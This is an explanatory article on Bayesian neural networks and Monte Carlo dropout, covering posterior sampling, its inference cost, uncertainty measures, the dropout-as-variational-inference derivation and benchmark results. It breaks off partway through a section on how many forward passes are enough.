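# The Cost of Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks: Monte Carlo Dropout, Inference Compute and Predictive Quality

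## Why does a Bayesian neural network need many forward passes for one prediction?

A neural network's weights are adjustable numbers that training sets to fit a set of examples. An ordinary network has one setting of the weights, so it makes a prediction in one forward pass, meaning one run from input to output. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights. Its prediction is an average over all plausible settings, with each counted in proportion to its plausibility given the training data. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners estimate it by running the network repeatedly with different weights. Fifty runs take about fifty times as much arithmetic as one. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) is a popular way to produce the different weights with little computation. It switches off randomly chosen units of the network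 in each run.

### One setting of the weights gives one answer

A classifier turns its final scores into probabilities for the possible classes, and the largest of these is its confidence. Consider a classifier with one input, x, and two classes, A and B. Every training example has an x between −2 and 2, with A more common on the left and B on the right. The network computes the score

f(x) = 1.5x + v · max(0, x − 2)

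and converts it into the probability of class B, 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). The second term is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the commonest kind of hidden unit, which stays at zero until its input turns positive. It is zero for every training example, so the data carry no information about the weight v. Ordinary training, with the usual penalty on large weights, leaves v at 0.

At x = 1 the probability of B is 0.82, which is reasonable. At x = 10, far outside the training data, the score is 15 and the probability of B is 0.9999997. If the points there belong to class A, the network is wrong with near-total confidence, and its output doesn't show that the answer is a guess.

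Large networks behave this way too. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 1 as almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. An input that moves outwards eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to distance. The theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have an upper limit, but the practical problem exists there too. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes confident errors on unfamiliar inputs as a common failure of ordinary networks.

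### Prior, likelihood, posterior and posterior predictive

The Bayesian remedy is to keep every setting of the weights that the data have not ruled out. It starts from a prior, p(w), a distribution over the weights w before any data arrive; a common choice is an independent bell curve (a Gaussian) around zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after seeing the data:

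p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

In the example, the likelihood is the same for every value of v, so the posterior for v is the same as the prior. If the prior is a bell curve centered at 0 with standard deviation 3, v = −3 is as plausible after training as v = 3.

A prediction for a new input x has to take all of these settings into account. The posterior predictive is the average of the network's output over the posterior:

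p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

To roughly approximate the full bell curve, suppose v takes the values −3, 0 and 3 with equal probability. At x = 10, where there were no data, the three networks give class B probabilities of 0.0001, 0.9999997 and practically 1. These average to 0.67, a much less certain prediction than any of the three networks makes alone. At x = 1, where there were data, all three give 0.82, so averaging doesn't change the prediction.

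Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) established this behaviour more generally in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They attribute the overconfidence mainly to using a single weight setting. For two-class ReLU networks, they proved, using a standard approximation to the average over weights, that a Gaussian distribution over the weights, even over only the last layer's weights, makes the confidence level off below 1 as the input moves away from the training data.

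### Why the average has no formula

The integral runs over every weight in the network, and the network's output is a non-linear function of those weights, because weights in one layer multiply the outputs of earlier layers and each product then passes through a ReLU or a similar function. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that even a linear classifier with a single layer of weights generally has no exact solution, because of the final conversion of scores into probabilities. Good approximations exist for that small case. One of them replaces a score with mean m and variance s² by m / √(1 + πs²/8). In the example, at x = 10, the full bell curve for v gives m = 15 and s = 24, and the formula puts the probability of B at about 0.73. Further out, the mean and the spread of the score both grow in proportion to x, so the probability settles near 0.69. This limit depends on the spread and can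 be too high. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) warn in a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, that Bayesian ReLU networks can remain overconfident very far from the data.

The integral that gives a deep network's Bayesian prediction has no closed-form solution. The posterior can't be computed exactly either, because the denominator p(D) in Bayes' rule is another integral over all the weights. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as integration over a multi-million-dimensional distribution with many separate peaks. Numerical integration on a grid is also impractical, since trying ten values for each of only twenty weights would take 10^20 forward passes.

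What remains is sampling. The Monte Carlo estimate draws T weight settings w₁, …, w_T from the posterior, runs the network once on the input x with each, and averages the resulting probabilities:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) · [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_T)]

Every term gets the same factor, 1/T, because more plausible settings of the network's weights already appear more often among the posterior draws. The formula does not depend on the number of weights, which is why the method is usable where a grid is not. The difference between this estimate and the true integral is the sampling error, which shrinks as T grows.

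Each draw of the weights needs its own forward pass, because changing one layer's weights changes everything the later layers compute. In the pruned image classifiers of *SoU-RHS* (2026), the arithmetic per prediction rises linearly with the number of samples, T. Practitioners usually use the same T for all inputs, easy or hard. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (2026) criticises this practice because it guarantees nothing about the accuracy of any particular average. Formulas that avoid sampling exist for special cases, such as networks with a distribution over the last layer only. But according to *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), no deterministic method for modern Bayesian networks in general has been widely adopted.

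### Why not average the weights and run the network once?

Averaging the T weight settings and making a single pass can give a different prediction from averaging the outputs of T passes. In the example, the average of v = −3, 0 and 3 is 0, and the network with v = 0 is the overconfident one from the beginning. It gives class B a probability of 0.9999997, while the average of the three outputs is 0.67.

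Averaging a network's weights can make its predictions useless, which is much worse than making them overconfident. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. The first unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second has −1 for both. Swapping the two units changes the sign of every weight but leaves the function the same. The average of the two settings has zeros everywhere, so its output is 0 for every input. Any network with interchangeable hidden units has many such equivalent settings, and they are one source of the separate peaks in the posterior.

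The two calculations are guaranteed to agree only when the output is linear in the weights. Even when their probabilities differ, they can favour the same class, as both favour class B in the example. Kristiadi and colleagues use an approximation under which the two calculations always favour the same class when there are only two classes, because the Bayesian average crosses 50 per cent at exactly the same inputs as the network with mean weights. They note that MC dropout does not have this property.

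Dropout networks ordinarily make predictions with an approximation called weight averaging. It needs only one forward pass, with dropout off and each weight scaled by the probability of keeping its unit.

When someone uses sampling to add error bars to a network already in service, the spread of the sampled outputs describes the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, which generally differs from the original network's output. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) treats this mismatch as a key disadvantage of Monte Carlo sampling for detectors whose weights must not change.

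### Where the weight samples come from

Four families of methods supply the weight settings. They differ greatly in what they demand during training and in memory.

**Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC)** builds a long chain of weight settings whose distribution approaches the true posterior. It is the most faithful method, but for a long time it was too slow to be practical. In 2021 Izmailov and colleagues drew 720 samples for a small image classifier, using 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, report that with current methods and a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as ordinary training, at least for networks with millions of parameters. The main difficulty is now prediction, because every stored sample is a complete copy of the weights and needs its own forward pass. They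 report that a prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with an ordinary network, even when the passes are spread over several processor cores.

**Variational inference** fits a simple distribution to the posterior, usually an independent bell curve for each weight. Each weight then needs a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters, and training also requires random draws. In an image-classification comparison in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), the ordinary network has 2.25 million parameters and the variational one has 4.5 million. One pass takes 0.30 billion operations in the ordinary network and 0.34 billion in the variational one. The variational network uses 20 samples per prediction, so it needs 6.8 billion operations, about 23 times as many as one pass of the ordinary network.

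**Deep ensembles** are sets of networks, typically five or ten, that start from different random weights and train separately. They lack a fully Bayesian interpretation, as *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) notes, but practitioners use their members like posterior samples. Memory grows in proportion to the number of networks, which *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) lists as one obstacle to using ensembles on small devices. Training compute also grows with the number of networks, but the increase over other Bayesian methods can be small. In tests on models of the forces between atoms, *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) reports 1.3 hours of training for a five-network ensemble on the larger dataset, against 1.2 and 0.9 hours for two variational networks. The ensemble also needed the least compute for prediction.

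**MC dropout** starts from dropout, a standard training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step. The dropout rate is the probability that a unit is set to zero, and one random choice of units is a mask. MC dropout keeps using random masks at prediction time, so each pass runs a slightly different network. Its main attraction, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), is that it has the same number of parameters and the same training procedure as the ordinary network. It therefore stores only one copy of the weights, while MCMC and ensembles store several. The random masks define a distribution over weights, the dropout distribution, which approximates the true posterior. The gap between the two is the approximation error, and extra passes don't reduce it. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic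 Forward Pass* (2025) describes the method as simple but its uncertainty estimates as often much lower in quality.

All four share the cost of T passes at prediction. MC dropout saves on training and storage only.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The spread of the T outputs helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, define aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, such as sensor noise, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, and enough data can remove it. In the two-class example, the uncertainty behind the 0.82 at x = 1 is aleatoric, because all the plausible networks predict that the classes overlap there. The uncertainty behind the 0.67 at x = 10 is epistemic, because each network predicts one class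 with near certainty but the networks differ on which class. A few labelled examples around x = 10 would show which class is correct there.

When the output is a number instead of a class, each pass can predict a mean and a noise variance. The average of the noise variances is then the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means across passes is the epistemic uncertainty.

### Measures of predictive quality

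Two of the measures in common use need the correct answers.

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over test examples. Higher is better, but many papers report its negative, for which lower is better. It penalizes confident errors severely. If the true class at x = 10 is A, the single network scores −15 and the average of the three networks scores −1.1 (with natural logarithms). If the true class is B, the single network scores almost exactly 0 and the average scores −0.4, so the average's lower confidence makes its score modestly worse when the single network is right.

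Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a bin holds 100 predictions with a confidence of 90 per cent and 80 are right, its gap is 0.10. The result depends on the number of bins, and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) says in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that there is no single best number. A low calibration error does not make a model useful. With ten equally common classes, a model that always gives each class a probability of 10 per cent has an error of zero.

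Averaging can improve calibration even when no individual network is well calibrated. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that nearly every network sampled from their posterior may be highly overconfident while the averaged prediction is not. For some test images, some of their samples gave the correct class a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0.

The other two measures describe the prediction alone and need no correct answers. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c, where the sum runs over the classes c. It is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and it measures how much the passes disagree. Suppose a network classifies two photographs as cat, dog or fox, with three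 passes for each:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 (cat, dog, fox) | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Pass 2 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Pass 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Average prediction | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Predictive entropy | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Average entropy of the passes | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.70 | 0 |

The two photographs have the same averaged prediction and therefore the same entropy. Only the individual passes show that the sampled networks disagree about the first photograph but are all equally uncertain about the second. Researchers commonly interpret the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of the individual passes as aleatoric uncertainty.

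Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), however, in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either, depending on the model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, sometimes very inaccurately. MC dropout adds another reason for caution, because it measures disagreement between random masks of one trained network, and those masks may agree where samples from the true posterior would disagree.

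## How does Monte Carlo dropout approximate the posterior predictive?

Gal and Ghahramani (2016) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that ordinary dropout training already fits the dropout distribution to the posterior of a Bayesian model, up to some approximations. This result justifies using the dropout distribution in place of the posterior.

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout, which predates Monte Carlo dropout, to reduce overfitting. A network overfits when it fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. For each training example, dropout omits each hidden unit with probability 0.5, so no unit can rely on particular other units being present. The paper also described dropout as a very efficient way of averaging many networks, because each set of omitted units leaves a different, smaller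 network. At prediction time, practitioners used weight averaging, which gives no measure of uncertainty.

### From dropped units to random weights

Suppose a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs h by a weight matrix M. Dropout first multiplies each output h_j by a random number z_j, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the dropout rate is 1 − p. The layer then computes M(z ⊙ h), where ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. This equals (M diag(z))h, where diag(z) is a matrix with the z_j on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dropping unit j therefore has the same effect as zeroing column j of M, which holds all the weights leading out of that unit.

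So a dropout network is also a network with random weights:

W = M diag(z), with z_j ~ Bernoulli(p)

Bernoulli(p) is the distribution of a biased coin that gives 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p.

For example, suppose two hidden units feed one output through the weights +1 and −1, with a dropout rate of 0.2. Then M = (1, −1), and the dropout distribution for this layer gives W four possible values: (1, −1) with probability 0.64, (1, 0) with probability 0.16, (0, −1) with probability 0.16, and (0, 0) with probability 0.04. Training adjusts only M, because the practitioner chooses the dropout rate, which determines the probabilities.

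Dropping a unit sets all its outgoing weights to zero together, so the dropout distribution includes correlations between weights. The usual variational approach, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution, leaves these correlations out.

### Fitting the dropout distribution to the posterior

Variational inference fits a manageable distribution q(w) to the posterior by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. This is the average, under q, of log[q(w) / p(w | D)]. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The posterior contains the intractable p(D), but substituting Bayes' rule separates it from the rest:

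KL(q ‖ posterior) = log p(D) − E_q[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. Since log p(D) doesn't depend on q, the best q is the one that minimises

L = −E_q[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is small when weights drawn from q predict the training labels well, and the KL term is small when q stays close to the prior. Gal and Ghahramani use the dropout distribution as q, so minimising L means finding the best M. (Each layer also adds constants called biases, which dropout does not change.) They then turn L into the loss function of an ordinary dropout network.

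The expected log-likelihood is a sum over the N training examples, and each term is an average over all masks. Gal and Ghahramani replace each average with its value for one random mask, drawn separately for each example. This estimate is noisy but correct on average, and the many small updates of training smooth out the noise. Training therefore needs only one forward pass per example, as it does for any network. A prediction has no later updates to smooth out its noise, so it needs T passes.

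**The loss.** For regression, where the output is a number, they assume that the observed value y is the network's output ŷ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/τ. The number τ is the model precision. The negative log-likelihood of one example is then

−log p(y | x, w) = (τ/2)(y − ŷ)² + constant

This is the familiar squared error, multiplied by τ. For classification, the negative log-likelihood is already the standard training loss, and τ is 1.

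**The KL divergence to the prior.** Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/l², where l is the prior length-scale. A larger l means smaller weights and a smoother function. With probability 1 − p, a column of W is all zeros, and its negative log density under the prior doesn't depend on M. With probability p, it equals the corresponding column m of M, and its negative log density is l²‖m‖²/2 plus a constant, where ‖m‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The KL term is therefore approximately (p l²/2)‖M‖², plus terms that don't depend on M.

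That last step is a problem because a bell curve gives any single exact value a probability of zero, so the divergence between a distribution on a few exact points and a Gaussian prior is infinite. In the paper's appendix, released in 2015 under the same title, Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a bell curve so narrow that a computer would round its width to zero. They also assume that the layers have many units. The divergence then contains a very large term, but that term doesn't depend on M, so it doesn't affect training. The infinite divergence is one reason some researchers dispute that the method is Bayesian. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), Gal gives an alternative prior, restricted to a finite set of weight values, for which the match with dropout training is exact.

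Adding the terms and dividing by τN, which doesn't change the best M, gives

(1/N) Σ_n ½(y_n − ŷ_n)² + (p l² / 2τN) Σ_i ‖M_i‖²

The first sum runs over training examples and the second over layers. The biases add a similar term. An ordinary dropout network with weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, minimises

(1/N) Σ_n ½(y_n − ŷ_n)² + λ Σ_i ‖M_i‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two are the same when λ = p l² / (2τN). Anyone who trains a network with dropout and weight decay is therefore doing approximate variational inference, whether or not they intended to.

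### The model precision

Solving for τ gives the identity that links the training settings to the noise level:

τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

With 1,000 training examples, a keep probability of 0.9, a length-scale of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, τ is 4.5. The noise then has a variance of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.47. Halving the weight decay doubles τ, so a smaller weight decay corresponds to a model with less noise in the data.

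The formula depends on two conventions that vary between sources. Gal's thesis uses p for the probability of dropping a unit, so 1 − p appears where the 2016 paper has p. Many software packages also define the squared error without the factor ½, which removes the 2 from the denominator.

The identity does not determine the length-scale l. For the same network and weight decay, length-scales of 1 and 0.1 give values of τ that differ by a factor of 100. In practice, τ has to be chosen using data. In their regression experiments, Gal and Ghahramani fixed the length-scale, searched for the τ with the best log-likelihood on held-out data, and used the identity to set the weight decay. In his thesis, Gal recommends tuning the dropout rate on held-out data too, because the uncertainty estimates are otherwise poorly calibrated.

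### The link to deep Gaussian processes

Gal and Ghahramani (2016) claim that a network of any depth, with any non-linearity and dropout before every weight layer, is mathematically equivalent to an approximation to a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its covariance function specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another.

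To see the connection for one hidden layer, take the covariance function

C(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·x′ + b)]

where σ is the network's non-linearity and the average is over random weights w and biases b. Replacing this average with K random draws turns the process into a network with K hidden units and Gaussian priors on its weights. The last step is to approximate the posterior over those weights with the dropout distribution. The word "equivalent" thus applies after two approximations, a finite number of units and a restricted family of weight distributions. A trained dropout network need not behave much like an exact Gaussian process.

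The link does help explain the shape of the uncertainty, because each non-linearity corresponds to a different covariance function. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, and used them to predict values far beyond the end of the data. With weight averaging, a ReLU network predicted a nonsensical value with high confidence. MC dropout on the same network also predicted the wrong value, but its standard deviation grew with distance from the data. With the tanh function, which levels off for large inputs, the standard deviation stayed bounded.

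MC dropout also inherits a weakness from Gaussian processes. The size of a Gaussian process's error bars depends on the covariance function the user chose, and Gal's thesis concludes that MC dropout's uncertainty is not calibrated either. A standard deviation of 5 may be unusually large for one trained network and unusually small for another, so Gal suggests ranking a new input's uncertainty against the values for a validation set.

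The derivation above goes directly from a Bayesian neural network to dropout, as Gal's thesis does, so it doesn't need a Gaussian process. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, had already taken this route to cover convolutions, which slide a small filter across an image and may not have a Gaussian process counterpart. If a network has dropout only before its last layers, as image classifiers of the time usually did, only those layers are Bayesian, and the earlier layers act as a fixed transformation of the input.

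### Making a prediction

For a new input x, the algorithm is:

1. Take a network trained with dropout, and leave dropout on at the same rate.
2. Draw a random mask for every dropout layer, run the network on x, and store the output.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are T outputs, ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T, each from a new mask.
4. Average the outputs and measure their spread.

For regression, the predictive mean and variance are

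E[y] ≈ (1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t

Var[y] ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t² − E[y]²

The predictive variance is the sample variance of the T outputs plus the noise variance 1/τ. Suppose that four passes give 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4, and that τ is 4.5. The mean is 2.1, the sample variance is 0.035 and the noise variance is 0.222. The total is 0.257, for a standard deviation of 0.51. Most of this variance comes from the noise term, which is the same for every input, so only the sample variance can indicate that an input is unfamiliar. In the later method of Kendall and Gal, the network instead predicts a noise variance for each input.

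The log-likelihood of an observed value y does not use the mean and variance. It treats the prediction as a mixture of T bell curves, one centred on each output:

log p(y | x, D) ≈ log[(1/T) Σ_t √(τ/2π) · exp(−(τ/2)(y − ŷ_t)²)]

If τ is too high, the exponent magnifies every error. If it is too low, the factor √(τ/2π) shrinks and lowers the score.

For classification, each pass produces a score f_c for every class c. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by dividing e^(f_c) by the sum of the same expression over all classes. MC dropout averages the probabilities:

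p(y = c | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σ_t softmax_c(f_t)

The predictive entropy and the mutual information can be computed from the same T lists of probabilities. Gal's thesis adds a simpler measure, the variation ratio. To compute it, one draws a class label at random from each pass's probabilities and takes the share of labels that differ from the most common one.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the classification case with a network that recognises handwritten digits and has a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer. They rotated an image of the digit 1 to 12 angles and ran 100 passes at each. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images in the middle, the probability of a class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on the dropout mask, so one pass could give a digit a very high probability and the next a low one.

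The passes don't depend on each other, so a computer can run them at the same time. On this basis, the paper claims that running them takes no longer than ordinary dropout.

### Every mask of a two-unit network

The two-unit network described above is small enough that we can calculate the average exactly. Suppose the two hidden units have activations (outputs) of 1 and 2 for some input. Their outgoing weights are +1 and −1, and their weighted sum passes through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The dropout rate is 0.2, and the kept units are not rescaled.

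| Mask | Probability | Sum | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units kept | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Only the first kept | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second kept | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | −2 | 0 |
| Both dropped | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1 with probability 0.16 and 0 otherwise. Its true mean is 0.16, its variance is 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.134, and its standard deviation is 0.367. MC dropout's estimates approach these values as T grows, before the noise variance 1/τ is added.

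Weight averaging multiplies both weights by the keep probability of 0.8 and makes one pass. The sum is 0.8 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.8, which the ReLU turns into 0. The value −0.8 is the mean of the four sums in the table, weighted by their probabilities, so the error arises only at the ReLU, because the ReLU of an average is not the average of the ReLUs. Weight averaging also gives only one output, with no measure of spread, so it misses the 16 per cent of masks that give a different answer.

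Many implementations divide the surviving activations by the keep probability during training, so that the next layer receives the same total on average as it would without dropout. The output in the example is then 1.25 with probability 0.16, which gives a mean of 0.2. Weight averaging then uses the weights unchanged and still gives 0.

In a deep network, these errors pass from layer to layer. Gal and Ghahramani found that weight averaging performs badly in convolutional networks when dropout follows the convolutions. They thought this was why people commonly left dropout out of those layers, and they averaged stochastic passes instead.

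This example has only four masks, so we can list them all. A layer of 50 units has 2^50 masks, about 10^15, so MC dropout samples them instead.

### The 2016 regression experiment

Gal and Ghahramani tested the quality of dropout's uncertainty estimates on a benchmark from *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015). They compared dropout with a variational inference method from 2011 and with probabilistic backpropagation, which passes probability distributions instead of numbers forward through the network and then computes gradients backwards. The benchmark has ten regression datasets, with between 308 and 515,345 examples each. Each network had one hidden layer, mostly of 50 units.

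The dropout rate was 0.05 or 0.005, far below the usual 0.5, because the networks were so small. For most datasets the results are averages over 20 random divisions into training and test data. The error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and truth, and lower is better. For the log-likelihood, higher is better. Seven of the ten datasets show the pattern:

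| Dataset | Error: variational inference | Error: probabilistic backpropagation | Error: MC dropout | Log-likelihood: variational inference | Log-likelihood: probabilistic backpropagation | Log-likelihood: MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete Strength | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Energy Efficiency | 2.65 | 1.80 | 1.66 | −2.39 | −2.04 | −1.99 |
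| Power Plant | 4.33 | 4.12 | 4.02 | −2.89 | −2.84 | −2.80 |
| Protein Structure | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
| Year Prediction | 9.03 | 8.88 | 8.85 | −3.62 | −3.60 | −3.59 |

MC dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets. It also had the lowest error on every dataset except Yacht, though two of those results are ties after rounding. Gal and Ghahramani call the improvement significant. On Protein Structure it clearly is, since the error fell from 4.73 to 4.36 with standard errors of 0.01. On Boston Housing, the difference in error is 0.04 and the standard errors are almost 0.2, so the difference is too small to show which method is better.

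The dropout rate itself made a difference. When Gal and Ghahramani repeated the Boston experiment with the rate set to zero, the error was 3.07 and the log-likelihood −2.59. This network has a single setting of the weights, yet it performed almost as well as probabilistic backpropagation. Setting the rate to zero changes training as well as prediction, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. They report that averaging passes did better than weight averaging on the same kind of network, but give no figures.

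Two calculations suggest that MC dropout's score on this benchmark depends little on sampling. With 50 hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.005, 78 per cent of masks drop no hidden unit. A model with an error of 2.97 and the same error bar for every house would have a log-likelihood of about −2.51 on Boston Housing, only 0.05 below MC dropout's, so most of MC dropout's score probably comes from a well-chosen τ.

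The networks were also far from fully trained, because Gal and Ghahramani had limited training to match the running time of probabilistic backpropagation. In an October 2016 update, they reported results after ten times as much training. The Boston error fell to 2.80, and the Yacht error fell from 1.11 to 0.72, which is lower than with probabilistic backpropagation. A second hidden layer cut the Energy Efficiency error from 1.09 to 0.47. The update also corrected the standard errors, which the earlier version had overstated by a factor of 4.5.

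The short training affected later comparisons. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) found in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* that researchers had often compared new methods, trained until they stopped improving, with MC dropout trained for a fixed number of steps. Under equal conditions, MC dropout improved significantly and matched or beat methods whose inventors had claimed to surpass it.

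Extra passes do not explain the variation between reports. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) repeated the benchmark with 10,000 passes per prediction and obtained an error of 3.14 and a log-likelihood of −2.57 on the Boston dataset, both slightly worse than the 2016 figures.

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) argues that tests on datasets with few input features, using networks with one layer of 50 units, are unlike the settings in which deep learning succeeds. MC dropout ranked second to last in one comparison on these datasets, but the 2019 study found that, on a larger collection of retinal photographs, it gave better uncertainty estimates than variational inference with independent Gaussian distributions.

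### Why the method spread

MC dropout was easy to adopt because it adds no parameters and leaves training unchanged. By 2016, many networks already used dropout to reduce overfitting, and practitioners could obtain uncertainty estimates from them by changing only the prediction code. Gal and Ghahramani describe this as recovering information that had been thrown away.

The same argument covers other kinds of training noise. Gal's thesis derives equivalent results for multiplying units by Gaussian random numbers and for dropping individual weights instead of whole units.

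The samples can provide error bars and also guide exploration. In one of the 2016 experiments, a simulated agent learned to collect rewards in a small two-dimensional world using Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model at random and acts as if it were true. With dropout, this takes one stochastic pass per action. The agent reached an average reward above 1 after 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an agent that explored by sometimes moving at random.

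Researchers still choose MC dropout for its convenience. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, Barton, Sahlén and colleagues (2026) classified the light spectra of stars and galaxies in preparation for a survey that will collect up to 40 million of them. They compared an ordinary convolutional network, MC dropout, variational inference and a network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities, and judged MC dropout the most suitable. On real spectra, accuracy rose from 91.5 per cent with the ordinary network to 92.6 per cent with MC dropout, and on simulated spectra it rose from 92.8 to 93.9 per cent. The ordinary network was trained without dropout, so some of the gain may come from reduced overfitting rather than from averaging predictions.

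They also could not reuse that network as it was. They had to insert dropout layers, train again and search for a good dropout rate, which turned out to be between 8 and 18 per cent. Monte Carlo dropout provides uncertainty estimates without retraining only for networks that already contain dropout.

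## How many forward passes are enough?

Ten to fifty passes usually give a stable prediction, but a stable estimate of its uncertainty can take a few hundred. Published values of T, the number of passes, range from 5 to 10,000, largely because people use the outputs for different purposes. Predicting a class label takes the fewest passes, while detecting a rare output can take thousands.

These numbers concern only the sampling error, because extra passes don't reduce the approximation error.

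### The error of the averaged prediction

Take one trained network and one input, so that only the mask varies. Let μ be the mean output over all possible masks and s² the variance. Each pass draws its own mask independently, so the variance of the sum of T outputs is T s². Dividing the sum by T divides its variance by T²:

Var[ȳ_T] = T s² / T² = s² / T

Here ȳ_T is the average of the T outputs. Pim and Pryer (2026) state this result and the formula for the variance estimate given below in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*. The square root of the variance of ȳ_T, s/√T, is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. Halving it takes four times as many passes. A very large network needs no more passes than a small one if their outputs vary equally from mask to mask.

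The effect on accuracy follows from comparing the average with the correct value y:

E[(y − ȳ_T)²] = (y − μ)² + s²/T

The cross term vanishes because ȳ_T equals μ on average. The first term is the squared error that would remain after unlimited passes. Sampling adds s² to this error with one pass, 10 per cent of s² with 10 passes, and 2 per cent with 50. Going from 50 to 100 passes removes only another 1 per cent of s².

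Even the full s² may be small compared with the rest of the error. In the regression example with outputs of 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4, the noise variance is 0.222 and the best estimate of s² is 0.047. This estimate divides by three instead of four, for a reason given below. If both figures are right and the model's uncertainty is correct, unlimited passes leave an expected squared error of 0.269, the sum of the two. A single pass raises it by 17 per cent, and ten passes raise it by less than 2 per cent.

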